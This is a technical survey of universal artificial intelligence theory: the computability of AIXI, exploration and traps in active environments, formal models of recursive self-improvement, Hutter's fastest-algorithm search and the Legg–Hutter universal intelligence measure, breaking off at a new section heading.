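A function that is not computable, such as M(x), may still be limit computable, which means that a program's successive guesses converge to its value. Leike and Hutter compare such a program to an anytime algorithm, which one can stop at any moment to get a preliminary answer.

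They argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be at least limit computable, because an ordinary Turing machine can't approximate anything beyond that level, even with unlimited time. Going further takes a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program halts. They think an ideal that ordinary machines can't approximate would be useless as a guide for practical research.

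*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) shows that the predictions inside AIXI, which come from Solomonoff's prior, are limit computable. Each prediction is one value of M(x) divided by another. Estimates of M(x) can only rise, but while both estimates are rising, their ratio can rise or fall.

Choosing an action is harder because of ties. At m = 4 in the L/R example, both actions are worth exactly 2.0. This is easy to see with only two programs, but with all programs included, AIXI would have only estimates that keep changing. L might be ahead at 1.98 to 1.97, then R at 1.993 to 1.991, and so on without end. Both actions are equally good, but a program that always reports the current leader might never settle on either. Hutter had earlier described AIXI's actions as limit computable, and ties are one reason this isn't true in general.

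The remedy is to accept any policy whose value is within a small margin ε of the best. Leike and Hutter take one fixed, rounded estimate of each action's value, accurate to within ε/2, and compare these estimates instead of the true values. The margin can shrink to zero over time at any computable rate, so the policy loses little value.

Allowing the agent to fall short of the optimum by a small margin doesn't make it computable. Leike and Hutter construct a universal machine for which any agent within 1/9 of the optimum would solve the halting problem. The mixture gives a large weight to an environment with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives a reward of 1 if a given program halts, and otherwise the environment produces no further percepts. A nearly optimal agent takes the second action exactly when the program halts, so its choice would show whether the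 program halts.

Environments that stop responding cause another problem when the horizon is infinite. Some programs in the mixture print a few percepts and then run forever without printing another, and no general method can filter them out. The probabilities of the next percept therefore add up to less than 1. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes two interpretations of the missing probability. It may be a real chance that the sequence ends, which for an agent would be something like death, or it may be a defect of the predictor.

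Hutter's original definition for an infinite horizon counts only rewards in futures that never end. Leike and Hutter show where this leads with an environment in which one action pays 1 and then everything stops. The other action pays a tiny amount once and 0 forever after. The original definition picks the tiny amount, because it ignores the reward of 1 in a future that ends. They replace it with a recursive definition, close to the recursion for a known environment, which counts every reward the agent receives. This gives better choices and is also easier to approximate, as their upper bounds show:

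| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Known environment that never ends | limit computable | computable |
| AIXI, finite lifetime | one level above limit computable | limit computable |
| AIXI, infinite horizon, original definition | two levels above | one level above |
| AIXI, infinite horizon, recursive definition | one level above | limit computable |

A "level" is a step in the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by how powerful an oracle a machine would need to solve them. For the original definition with an infinite horizon, Leike and Hutter also prove that on some universal machines even an approximate version is not limit computable. Their lower bounds for the other versions of AIXI are weaker, so the exact agent could be at a lower level than the one in the table.

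A program can approximate one infinite-horizon version of AIXI to within any margin, so the search for a perfect agent succeeded by its own standard. That standard is low because it puts no limit on how long the approximation takes. Hutter had already called the convergence extremely slow and of no direct practical use. Limiting the running time of the programs in the mixture works for predicting sequences, but he reports that it fails for AIXI. His computable variant, AIXItl, instead limits the length and running time of the policies it considers.

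## Prediction, games and optimisation rewritten as interaction

Most textbook problems in computer science have no environment that provides rewards, but one can usually be added. Hutter does this for four kinds of problem to support his claim that AIXI covers every task that requires intelligence. In each case he starts with an agent given the relevant probabilities and argues that it does as well as a method designed for the problem. He then replaces those probabilities with the universal prior.

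| Problem | Action | Observation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence prediction | a guess at the next bit | none | 1 if right, 0 if wrong |
| Strategic games | a move | the opponent's reply | 0 until the end, then 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss |
| Function minimisation | a trial input y | the value f(y) | −f(y) |
| Supervised learning | an answer | an example, or a question without its answer | 1 if right, 0 if wrong |

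### What the loop adds to each problem

An agent that predicts bits needs no observation because the reward already reveals the right bit. If it guesses 1 and gets a reward of 0, the bit was 0. It learns the same thing whichever bit it guesses, so an agent that knows the probabilities can pick the more likely bit each time. Neither planning ahead nor the interaction loop improves its results. The reward is enough only because a bit has two possible values. With ten possible digits, a reward of 0 would leave nine candidates, so the environment would also have to show the correct digit.

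In a game, the opponent's moves depend on the agent's own. Hutter considers an opponent that plays minimax, always choosing the move that gives it the best result if the agent replies as well as possible. An agent that knows this and looks ahead to the end of the game also plays minimax. Against a weaker opponent, minimax isn't always best. The agent maximises its expected reward against the actual opponent, so it can set a trap that this opponent is likely to miss.

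AIXI has to learn both the rules and the opponent's habits. Hutter has the agent play a series of games, because the only informative reward in each game comes at the end. If illegal moves lose immediately, he expects the agent to learn the legal moves first, then to drag out losing games, and eventually to win some by luck. He argues this informally and does not estimate how many games it would take. He also suggests that a teacher could speed up learning by rewarding roughly the better half of the agent's moves and punishing the rest, since feedback carries the most information when both outcomes are equally likely.

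In function minimisation, the agent looks for an input y that makes f(y) as small as possible. Hutter uses a small example to show why it must plan ahead. Two inputs, 0 and 1, each have a value from 1 to 4, with all combinations equally likely. The agent tries input 0 and gets 2. Input 1 has an expected value of 2.5, so an agent that minimises only the next value keeps choosing input 0, gets 2 each time and never tries input 1.

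Suppose instead that the agent minimises the sum of the values over the next n cycles. Staying with input 0 gives a total of 2n. Trying input 1 gives 2.5 on average in the first cycle. After that the agent uses the better input, which gives 1.75 per cycle on average, because input 1 has a one in four chance of having the value 1. The expected total is 2.5 + 1.75(n − 1), which is less than 2n if n is greater than 3.

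The choice of reward also affects whether the agent explores. *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008) defines a similar problem in which the agent looks for a maximum, but its reward in each cycle is the best value it has found so far. A bad trial then doesn't lower the reward, so even an agent that looks only one cycle ahead will try new inputs as long as one of them might give a higher value.

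How much the loop helps depends on what is known about f. For a salesman who wants the shortest route through 20 towns, f is the length of a route, which a program can calculate without interacting with an environment. An agent that knows f gives the shortest route in its first cycle. But there are 19!/2 routes, about 6 × 10¹⁶, and the number of cycles doesn't include the time needed to compare them. Hutter calls it "simply an overkill" to use AIXI for such simple problems. At the other extreme, an agent tries to find paintings that a person likes. Nobody can write down this f, so the agent has to show the person paintings and ask.

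In Hutter's version of supervised learning, some observations are examples, such as an object with the label "tree", and others are questions, such as an object with no label. The agent learns much faster from the examples than from the rewards. A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit, so if the shortest description of the correct answers takes 1,000 bits, an agent without examples needs at least about 1,000 cycles and usually far more. An example can carry many bits, and an agent can learn the correct answers from examples alone. It then needs the rewards only to learn to give those answers when asked. Hutter argues, again informally, that this last step takes a small, constant amount of information. AIXI would therefore learn to use a teacher's examples, although nothing in its formula refers to teachers.

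### Passive and active environments

Legg calls an environment passive if the agent's actions cannot affect its future observations, though they may affect its rewards. The movement of the planets is passive, and so is the stock market for an investor who is not rich enough to move prices. Sequence prediction and the usual form of supervised learning are also passive, since the agent's answers affect only its rewards.

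Games are active because the opponent responds to the agent's moves, and function minimisation is active because the agent sees the function's value only at the inputs it tries.

An environment can be active in two rather different ways. In a bandit, named after the slot machine, the agent pulls one of several levers, each with a fixed but unknown probability of paying out. Pulling one lever doesn't change any of them, so the agent's choice affects only what it earns and learns in that cycle. In a Markov decision process, the next percept depends on the last observation as well as the latest action, so an action can also change what is possible later.

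### Solomonoff's bound

For passive prediction, Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the total error over an infinite sequence is finite. Let ξₜ be the universal predictor's probability that bit t is 0, given all the earlier bits, and let μₜ be the true probability. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. Then, apart from a constant that depends on the universal machine:

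Σ{t} E[(ξₜ − μₜ)²] ≤ ½ · ln 2 · K

The bound on AIXI's predictions generalises this result to environments that respond to actions.

Solomonoff's proof uses one property of the prior, which is that it gives the true probability distribution a weight of at least 2^−K. The predictor therefore gives any string at least 2^−K times its true probability, so the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the predictor's is at most K · ln 2. The sum of the squared errors is at most half the expected value of this logarithm.

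In the simpler case where the sequence is not random, suppose a program of K bits prints it and the predictor always guesses the bit with more weight behind it. When a guess is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight belongs to programs that printed the wrong bit, and the predictor drops them. After n errors, at most 2^−n of the weight is left. The correct program keeps its weight of 2^−K, so n cannot be greater than K. If the sequence has a 1,000-bit program, the predictor makes at most 1,000 errors, however long the sequence is.

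If the sequence is random, even a predictor that knows the true probabilities makes errors. Hutter gives a bound on how many more the universal predictor makes. If K is 1,000 and the informed predictor makes a million errors on average, the universal predictor makes at most about 54,000 more on average.

AIXI has a much weaker guarantee, even when its only task is to predict bits. For a version that looks one cycle ahead, Hutter could prove only that the number of errors is at most proportional to 2^K, not K. AIXI's hypotheses include programs that would reward neither guess, so the programs that support the guess it picks may have little weight. A wrong guess might then rule out only one program. Hutter suspects the true number of errors is closer to K, partly because he could not find a sequence on which AIXI does worse.

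### Good predictions, poor choices

Solomonoff's argument works because each new bit tests every program, whatever the predictor guessed. In an active environment, a percept tests only the programs' predictions for the action the agent took.

The two programs in the L/R example both give a reward of 0.5 for L and differ only in the reward they give for R. Suppose a batch learner receives a log that contains only L actions. Both programs predict every entry perfectly, so their weights stay at 0.8 and 0.2 however long the log is. The learner's prediction error on the log is zero, but if the longer program is correct, always playing L earns only half of the available reward.

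Running the learner again after each action doesn't help if it always recommends the action with the highest expected next reward. L has an expected reward of 0.5 and R only 0.2, so the learner recommends L, adds another L to the log and recommends L again. To recommend R, it has to take into account what it would learn from R and how long it could use that information, as AIXI does.

Even an agent that explores may learn slowly. In an example from Legg, the agent faces N buttons, one of which gives a reward of 1 every time. Each wrong press rules out only one button. Specifying one of 1,024 buttons takes 10 bits, but an unlucky agent presses 1,023 wrong ones first. With 20 bits, the worst case is more than a million wrong presses. If the environment revealed the correct button after every press, the agent would make at most one wrong press. That version would be passive, differing from the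 original only in that the agent's choice would not affect what it sees.

In HeavenHell, Hutter's pair of environments, the agent's first action fixes every reward at 1 or 0. An agent can recover from pressing the wrong button, but not from choosing the wrong first action here. Legg describes that first action as a choice between two unmarked doors.

Over m cycles, an agent that always picks the same door gets m in one environment and 0 in the other. An agent that tosses a coin averages m/2 in both. No policy can guarantee a higher average, because one that picks the first door with probability p averages pm in one environment and (1 − p)m in the other. An agent that knows the environment always gets m.

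The agent can infer from the first reward which environment it is in, and then predict every later reward perfectly. Its prediction errors are as small as Solomonoff's bound suggests, but it may already have lost all the reward it could have earned. In passive prediction, as Legg points out, a mistake has no consequences beyond the current cycle. In the door example, the loss grows with m, although a single bit is enough to distinguish the two environments. Hutter therefore concludes that no useful bound on an active agent's performance can depend on the environment's complexity alone.

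Neither Hutter nor Legg regards this as a flaw in AIXI, since every agent without the missing information has the same problem. The problem does show that "optimal" needs a different meaning in active environments.

### Mistakes an agent can recover from

Hutter suggests comparing each decision with the best one available after the same history, so choosing the wrong door counts as one error instead of m lost rewards. This seems fairer to the agent, but *AIXIjs* (2017) points out that once an agent is in a trap with no exit, every policy counts as asymptotically optimal, because no other policy could do better from there. In an uncertain environment with traps, an agent can be asymptotically optimal only if it explores so much that it eventually falls into them.

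Thompson sampling, another way to choose actions, illustrates the problem. The agent picks one hypothesis at random according to the current weights, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. In the L/R example, it picks the longer program 20% of the time and then plays R. The probability that it hasn't tried R after 20 picks is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, 2016) proves that the expected gap between this agent's value and the best value available given its history tends to zero. But if R leads to a trap, the agent will almost certainly enter it eventually. To bound the agent's regret, the total reward it loses compared with the best policy, the paper has to assume that the agent can recover from mistakes.

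Legg instead looks for environments in which a general agent can learn to do as well as one that knows the environment. He uses Hutter's theorem that if one agent can do this in every environment of a class, then so can an agent that works like AIXI but whose prior covers only that class. Legg shows that such an agent exists for classification problems, bandits and repeated games of fixed length. He derives this from the case of ergodic Markov decision processes, where the right actions can always undo the long-term effects of a mistake.

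This covers many ordinary problems, but someone has to know beforehand that the environment belongs to a class without traps. AIXI's prior includes environments like the two doors. The result also doesn't cover speed. Legg notes that in his version of function maximisation, any agent that tries every possible input qualifies, because it will eventually find the best one.

### When a batch model is enough

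Any batch problem can be written as a single exchange in the interaction loop, with the input as a percept and the output as the action that follows. An interactive problem cannot be rewritten as a batch problem if the environment is unknown and responds to the agent's actions. This is the main reason to prefer the interactive model, rather than any difference in computing power.

A batch learner can do just as well if its outputs don't affect its later inputs and its data cover the relevant choices. In one of Legg's examples, a program receives patients' measurements along with their diseases and has to diagnose new patients. As long as its answers don't affect which patients it sees or their records, it can learn from all the examples before answering any questions. If a hospital starts using the answers to decide which patients to test, later records will depend on earlier answers, and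 the problem will no longer be passive.

Good data can be better than exploration. With a single R in the log, the learner could solve the L/R problem without risking a reward of 0. A record of what happened when someone else opened a door in the same building would solve even the two-door problem, which no agent can reliably solve by trial and error. But the log has to come from someone who tried the relevant action. A log from someone who always played L doesn't show what R yields, however long it is.

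The batch model also makes it easy to define correctness. A sorting program is correct if, for every list, it halts and returns the same items in order. Anyone can check an output against its input without knowing where the list came from or what will happen to it next. By contrast, the two-door example has no correct first action unless we specify how likely each environment is. AIXI's prior supplies these probabilities, but they depend on the choice of universal machine.

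Running time is also easy to define in the batch model, as the number of steps between receiving the input and halting, usually expressed as a function of the input's length. This definition makes it possible to compare the speed of two route-finding programs, which Hutter's loop does not allow.

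## Self-improving programs that have no environment

In the batch model, a correct sorting program can still be improved, since another program might sort the same lists in fewer steps. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, lists several ways a program can get better at a fixed task: using less time or memory, making fewer errors, or finding closer approximations to the best answer.

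Yampolskiy also distinguishes gains within a complexity class from a move to a better class. Complexity classes group problems by how quickly the time or memory they need grows with the size of the input. For an input of size n = 50, a program that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10¹⁵ steps, and a program twice as fast still needs about 5 × 10¹⁴. A program that takes n³ steps needs 125,000. Yampolskiy points out that constant factors can reverse the order in practice. A program that takes 1,000,000n steps is slower than one that takes n² steps whenever n is less than a million.

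These measures suit a program with one task. He warns that in general-purpose software, a gain in one area may come with a loss in another. Yampolskiy goes further in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, writing that no change is strictly an improvement. He asks how to compare a program that is better at chess with one that is better at poker. The general claim is too strong, because a sorting program that becomes faster on every list and needs no more memory has lost nothing. But ranking the chess program against the poker program requires deciding how much each game counts.

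A program can change itself without improving. Some computer viruses rewrite their own code only to avoid detection. Other programs tune their own parameters and get better at their task, but not at tuning. Yampolskiy reserves "recursive self-improvement" for programs that also get better at improving themselves. His definition includes designing a faster kind of memory but not buying more memory. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that some people use the term whenever a model's abilities help produce better models, while others use it only when this feedback is strong.

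A program that works on its own code may soon run out of improvements. Yampolskiy gives the example of an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs faster, applied to itself. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more passes nothing changes.

### A program that writes its successor

In June 2008, Mahoney asked an advanced-AI mailing list whether anyone had a model of recursive self-improvement (*Is there a model for RSI?*, 2008). He ruled out genetic algorithms, which make random changes and let an external test select the results. He also ruled out agents that receive outside information on how to improve. That September he posted his own draft definition, which Yampolskiy restates.

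A goal is a function G that gives every natural number a score. Let P(t) be the number that program P outputs when run on input t for at most t steps, or 0 if it doesn't halt in that time. P has goal G if extra time never lowers the score of its output and enough extra time always raises it. Roughly, program Q improves on P if both have goal G and Q scores higher in the same time.

Given the input −1, a program outputs another program instead of an answer. P₁ is recursively self-improving if P₁(−1) = P₂, P₂(−1) = P₃ and so on forever, and each program improves on the one before.

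A very simple program can meet these conditions. Suppose the goal is to output large numbers, so G(x) = x. Program i outputs i × t when its input is t, and a copy of itself with i + 1 in place of i when its input is −1. Given enough time to finish the multiplication, program 1 outputs t, program 2 outputs 2t, program 3 outputs 3t, and the improvement never ends. But a programmer could have written program 1,000,000 at the start. Mahoney described his own example program as "rather trivial".

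He also proved that the algorithmic complexity of the nth program, meaning the length of the shortest program that outputs it, grows at most logarithmically:

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + O(log n)

The reason is that P₁ and n are enough to reconstruct Pₙ. Running P₁ on −1 produces the next program, and running each new program on −1 produces the one after it, until Pₙ appears. Writing down n takes about log₂ n bits, which is 20 bits for the millionth program and 30 for the billionth. Yampolskiy concludes that such a program could gain very little knowledge in practice.

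Mahoney had earlier listed a stronger objection, that a Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity. Peter de Blanc answered with a machine that copies itself and adds 1 to a model number in each copy. It has infinitely many different descendants, but only finitely many machines are no more complex than the first, so some machine in the line must output one more complex than itself. McCabe (2008) agreed in a reply on the same mailing list, but thought complexity was the wrong quantity to measure, because a billion PCs are not much more complex than one PC but can do far more.

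### Code, data and outside information

Denis (2008), another member of the list, pointed out a weakness in the definition. Since programs are data, there is no substantial difference between a program that rewrites itself and one that only changes its data. A fixed program could generate P₂, P₃ and so on in its memory and always run the latest. Mahoney accepted the point and wrote that his definitions did not distinguish recursive self-improvement from an ordinary program whose results improve with more time.

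*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) proves that one fixed Turing machine can simulate a program through every rewrite of its solver, its tests and the part that proposes improvements, as long as an ordinary program can carry out each change. Self-modification alone therefore cannot make an uncomputable function computable, however many times the program rewrites itself.

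After this exchange, Mahoney tried to define recursive self-improvement by where its information comes from. Under his definition, the process can use no outside information that was unavailable at the start, and the improving agents must know the goal, how to compute it and how to test their progress. He was willing to count books on how to write books, and computers that help to design faster computers, but he excluded machine learning, human education and evolution. He asked how to express this distinction "as a property of Turing machines".

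Mahoney's conditions favour a machine that receives no input after the start. They would exclude the improvement that an agent like AIXI makes by learning from percepts, although he does not compare this approach with an AIXI-style model in his messages.

Without an environment, the program has to evaluate its successors itself. In a message from June 2008, Mahoney considered tests that are hard to pass but easy to check. For example, a program could make a randomly altered copy of itself and play chess against it, with the loser deleted. After many rounds, the survivor should play very well. But a copy might not follow the rules, and improvement would stop once the programs had solved chess.

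Factoring ever larger numbers would avoid that limit, though the test would still measure only factoring. Mahoney objected that nobody has proved factoring to be hard, and that people believe it is hard only because many have tried and failed. Even a problem that is hard in general has many easy cases, and he argued that choosing hard ones takes as much intelligence as solving them. That last claim is doubtful for factoring, because anyone can multiply two large random primes to get a number that is hard to factor by any widely known method on ordinary computers, even though no proof guarantees it.

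### What a closed program can gain

The blog post *Complexity and Intelligence* argues that a better program need not be more complex, so the logarithmic bound need not be a serious limit. A few million random changes to a program would make it far more complex without improving it. Conversely, a 400-bit program might simulate a universe whose inhabitants develop science and computers. Everything those inhabitants learned would add almost nothing to the program's complexity.

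*Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* makes a similar point about programs that predict. A poor predictor can be very complex because a full description of it has to include all its mistakes. One commenter compares two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. The first stores a hundred positions of the ball and draws straight lines between them, while the second uses the equation of a parabola. The second program can be both simpler and more accurate.

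The post adds that complexity doesn't measure running time, which a program can improve without any outside information. In Lu's example, a program answers yes-or-no questions about numbers by a slow general method. In its spare time, it can work out the answers for 0, 1, 2 and so on, storing them in a table. The range of questions it can answer quickly then grows without limit, although it could have answered all of them from the start.

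### The fastest algorithm, up to a factor of five

In 1973, Leonid Levin partly answered the question of how much speed can be gained, for problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as factoring an integer. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) describes his method, which runs all programs side by side, gives a program of l bits a share 2^(−l) of the time, and checks each output until one is correct. If a program of l bits would solve the problem in t steps, including the check, the search takes fewer than 2^(l+1) · t steps. Even for a 20-bit program, the factor 2^(l+1) is about two million.

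Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, replaces most of this search through programs with a search through proofs. His algorithm, M, starts with any program that solves the problem, however slowly, or with a formal specification of the function to compute. For each input x it does three things at once:

1. It spends 10% of its time listing all possible proofs. Whenever one shows that a program p always gives the same outputs as the original and never exceeds a time bound t, M adds the pair to a list.
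2. It spends another 10% calculating the listed time bounds for x, and keeps track of the smallest.
3. It spends the remaining 80% running the program with the smallest bound found so far, first for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, until a run finishes.

For every program p with such a proof, Hutter shows that:

time of M on x ≤ 5 · t(x) + d · (time to calculate t(x)) + c

The constants d and c depend on p but not on x. The factor of 5 comes from the third part, where each run is twice as long as the one before. The successful run may therefore be allowed up to twice as many steps as it needs, and all the earlier runs together add about the same number. That makes at most 4t(x) steps, and since the third part gets only 80% of the time, the total is at most 5t(x).

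Hutter's example is multiplying two n × n matrices. The standard method takes n²(2n − 1) operations, and a known faster method takes time proportional to n^2.81. When he wrote, nobody knew whether some algorithm could do it in time proportional to n² log n. If such an algorithm exists, with a proof and a time bound that is quick to calculate, then M is at most about five times slower than that algorithm on large matrices, even though M's programmer has never seen it.

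Some problems have no fastest program, because for every program there is a much faster but larger one. Hutter avoids this difficulty by considering only programs with proofs. He also shows that, among these, a larger program can save at most a finite number of steps and cannot change how quickly the running time grows. M is short, since it needs only the specification and a fixed amount of extra code.

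No provable rewrite can beat M by more than a factor of 5 on large inputs. But for any input that people will ever use, nearly all the possible gain from self-improvement remains, because the constant c is so large. Hutter calls the bounds on his constants "tremendous". The constant c is more than 2 to the power of the proof's length in bits, so for a proof of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, it exceeds 10³⁰⁰ steps.

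Chedid proposes a variant and calculates that its running time is at most t(x) times a factor that grows with the square of the proof's length, without a large additive constant. His calculation assumes that the search stops within t(x) steps. But the algorithm considers a proof of l bits only after its time allowance has reached 2^l, so a short calculation that depends on a long proof would still be delayed.

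Reusing earlier work is a better way to reduce the computation. M restarts its search for every input. If it kept its list of proved programs on a persistent tape, it would have to find each proof only once. Chedid recalls Solomonoff's related 1985 suggestion to build new programs from references to earlier solutions. If a solution takes 60 bits from scratch but 20 bits as a list of references, the factor in Levin's search falls from about 2⁶⁰ to 2²⁰, a trillionfold reduction.

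M also cannot use fast, correct programs that have no proof of correctness. If a program is provably correct but has no time bound that is quick to calculate, as with some methods for the travelling salesman problem, the factor of 5 becomes a huge constant. Hutter adds that the theorem doesn't help with poorly specified problems, for which nobody can state what an equivalent program would have to compute.

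### Four programs and a score

M searches for faster programs, but its way of searching never improves. *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) models improvement in the search itself. In this model, each program in a finite set generates other programs with fixed probabilities. The aim is to reach one target program, and a program's score is the expected number of steps from it to the target. The current program generates a candidate, which replaces it if the candidate's score is lower.

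In Wang's example there are four programs, and program 1 is the target:

| Current program | Generates 1 | Generates 2 | Generates 3 | Generates 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 4/3 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 8/3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.42 | about 3.06 |

The scores depend on which replacements the system accepts, which in turn depends on the scores. Wang resolves this circularity by working outwards from the target, whose score is 0. Program 2 generates the target three times out of four, so it needs 1/0.75 = 4/3 steps on average. At this stage program 3 would need 4 steps and program 4 would never reach the target, so program 2 is the next best and its score is final.

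Programs 3 and 4 can now use program 2 as a stepping stone. Let E be the expected number of steps from program 3. After one step it has reached the target with probability 0.25, moved to program 2 with probability 0.25, or stayed where it is:

E = 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 4/3 + 0.5E, so E = 8/3

Program 4 can't generate the target itself, but it can generate a program that does, so its equation is E = 1 + 0.58 × 4/3 + 0.42E, which gives about 3.06. The option to switch to a better generator reduces program 3's expected search from 4 steps to 8/3.

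Wang then simulated random sets of 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 2²⁰ (about a million) programs. The starting program generated all programs with equal probability, and each of the others favoured a random subset of 10 to 100 programs. The expected number of steps grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of programs. All 100 further runs with 2²⁰ programs reached the target. A search that tried programs at random would need about a million attempts on average.

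The scores made this speed possible, but Wang acknowledges that calculating them takes longer than trying every program. The calculation also starts from the target program, so anyone who can do it already has what the search is meant to find. Still, the simulation shows that self-improvement could be fast if a program's ability to improve other programs could be measured with little computation. Wang suggests scoring programs by testing them on design tasks, but leaves open what happens if those scores are noisy or biased.

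### Doing without a teacher

Mahoney allowed no outside information. Lu starts with a program that gets information from a teacher, and asks when the program can prove that it no longer needs any. The teacher answers yes-or-no questions about numbers according to a fixed rule hidden from the program. The program can revise its method for choosing questions, but not the check that determines whether it has finished.

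In Lu's example, the answer depends only on the last three binary digits of a number. The rule uses some of these digits, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of the digits it uses are 1. Suppose the true rule uses the last two digits. The program queries 3, 5 and 6, which end in 011, 101 and 110, and receives the answers 0, 1 and 1. A rule that uses only the third digit from the end gives the same three answers but a different answer for 1, so these three correct answers are not enough to identify the true rule.

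The question about 6 was useless because its answer always follows from the answers for 3 and 5. Adding the binary digits of 3 and 5 without carrying gives 6. Asking about 1 instead would have settled the rule. Lu proves that the program can safely drop the teacher exactly when every possible input can be made by adding inputs it has already asked about in this way. If that takes r independent questions, r answers are enough. No method of choosing questions can guarantee success with fewer, because there are 2^r possible rules and, in the worst case, each answer leaves at least half of the remaining ones.

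Revising the method can still make more answers certain earlier. In one of Lu's experiments, the most common inputs changed halfway through. After the change, a program that revised its list of questions was certain of about 50% of answers on average while it was still learning, compared with 9% for a program with a fixed list. A simple rule that always chose the question covering the most sampled inputs reached 53% with far less computation.

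This requires a description of which questions are enough. The description is obvious for the last three digits, but Lu proves that no general procedure can find one for arbitrary programs. Take any program e, and consider a feature of the number n that is 1 if e halts within n steps and 0 otherwise. This feature is easy to compute for every n. If e never halts, the feature is always 0 and no question is needed, but if e halts, one question is necessary. A general procedure would have to distinguish these two cases for every e, which would solve the halting problem.

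The same difficulty arises with only two candidate rules, one that always answers 0 and one that answers with this feature. A procedure would have to supply a finite list of questions that separates the two rules if they differ. Checking the feature on that list would then show whether e halts. If the candidates are guaranteed to differ, the program can try numbers until it finds a difference. Without that guarantee, the search may never end, because two programs can look different and compute the same thing.

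A program without such a description may have to use a less certain sign that it has learned enough. Lu compared several stopping rules on tasks with 8, 12 or 16 digits, with the aim of dropping the teacher only if the program would be wrong on at most 2% of inputs. In one condition, 90% of inputs came from a restricted set and 10% from all possible inputs. Each rule had 600 trials:

| When the program drops the teacher | Dropped | Dropped with error above 2% | Answers used on average |
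|---|---|---|---|
| Its predictions have stopped changing | 99.8% | 32.2% | 27 |
| It passes a statistical test on fresh questions | 88.0% | 0% | 1,033 |
| Randomly drawn questions have covered everything | 76.0% | 0% | 29 |
| It has asked a known sufficient set of questions | 100% | 0% | 12 |

The program that waited for its predictions to settle dropped the teacher when its risk was above the limit in 193 of the 600 trials. It had checked for changes on a sample of 128 inputs, most from the restricted set. A rule that is right on that set can be wrong on half of all possible inputs, which in this condition gives an error of 5%. When only 1% of inputs came from outside the restricted set, the same mistake gave an error of 0.5%, and the program exceeded the limit in only 4 of 600 trials.

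## The Legg–Hutter measure: ranking agents by expected reward

A program with a fixed task improves by making fewer errors or taking less time, but an agent that collects rewards is harder to judge. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) compares two agents. One quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 in every cycle. The other explores for 80 cycles, averaging only 0.2, and then earns 1 in every cycle. After 100 cycles their totals are 90 and 36, but the totals are equal at cycle 640 and the explorer leads from then on. Which agent is better depends on the horizon, and the ranking might also be different in another environment.

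### One number for every agent

Legg and Hutter describe intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they turn this description into a formula. Let V(π, μ) be the expected total reward of policy π in environment μ, and let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program for μ. The score of a policy, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is:

Υ(π) = Σ{μ} 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

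The sum includes every computable environment whose total reward can never exceed 1. This limit keeps the score finite and removes the need to choose a horizon, because each environment determines how much reward it gives early and late.

The weights favour simple environments, in keeping with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Legg and Hutter point out that ordinary intelligence tests rely on the same principle. For example, the expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a polynomial of degree four also fits and gives 58. In another example, someone lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each one. You get the note whenever you answer yes, but unknown to you, a yes in the 13th round will get you shot. They argue that yes is still the intelligent answer in that round, even though a dim person might survive by saying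 no. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

Two small environments, slightly simplified from Legg and Hutter, show how the score works. In both, the agent can either climb or rest.

- **Alternation.** In cycle k the agent gets 2^(−k) if its action differs from its previous one, and 0 otherwise. The first cycle pays nothing.
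- **Slide.** Resting at the bottom of a playground slide in cycle k pays 2^(−k−4). Climbing pays 0, but in the next cycle the agent slides down whatever it does, which pays 2^(−k) for that cycle.

One policy always climbs. It earns nothing in Alternation, and in Slide it earns 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 1/3. Another policy alternates, starting with rest. It earns 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1/2 in Alternation. In Slide it gets 1/32 for resting in the first cycle and then slides down in cycles 3, 5, 7 and so on, for a total of about 0.198. Suppose the shortest program for Alternation takes 10 bits and the one for Slide takes 12:

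| Policy | Reward in Alternation | Reward in Slide | Contribution to Υ, in millionths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always climb | 0 | 0.333 | 81 |
| Alternate, starting with rest | 0.5 | 0.198 | 537 |

The full score adds up such contributions from infinitely many environments, but one can sometimes still see how two agents compare. Legg and Hutter argue that the chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because chess is only one environment and has a small weight. A simple learner would score higher. It would record the average reward after each pair of observation and action, and usually choose the action with the highest average for its current observation. This learner would fail in Alternation because it doesn't remember its last action. A version with a longer memory would succeed there, and one that also looked two rewards ahead would learn to climb the slide. Legg and Hutter are unsure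 how well a human would do, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

No program can compute Υ exactly, because no program can compute K. Legg and Veness (2011) point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it difficult to build a practical test. Υ also does not account for how long an agent takes to choose its actions.

### Why AIXI cannot improve its score

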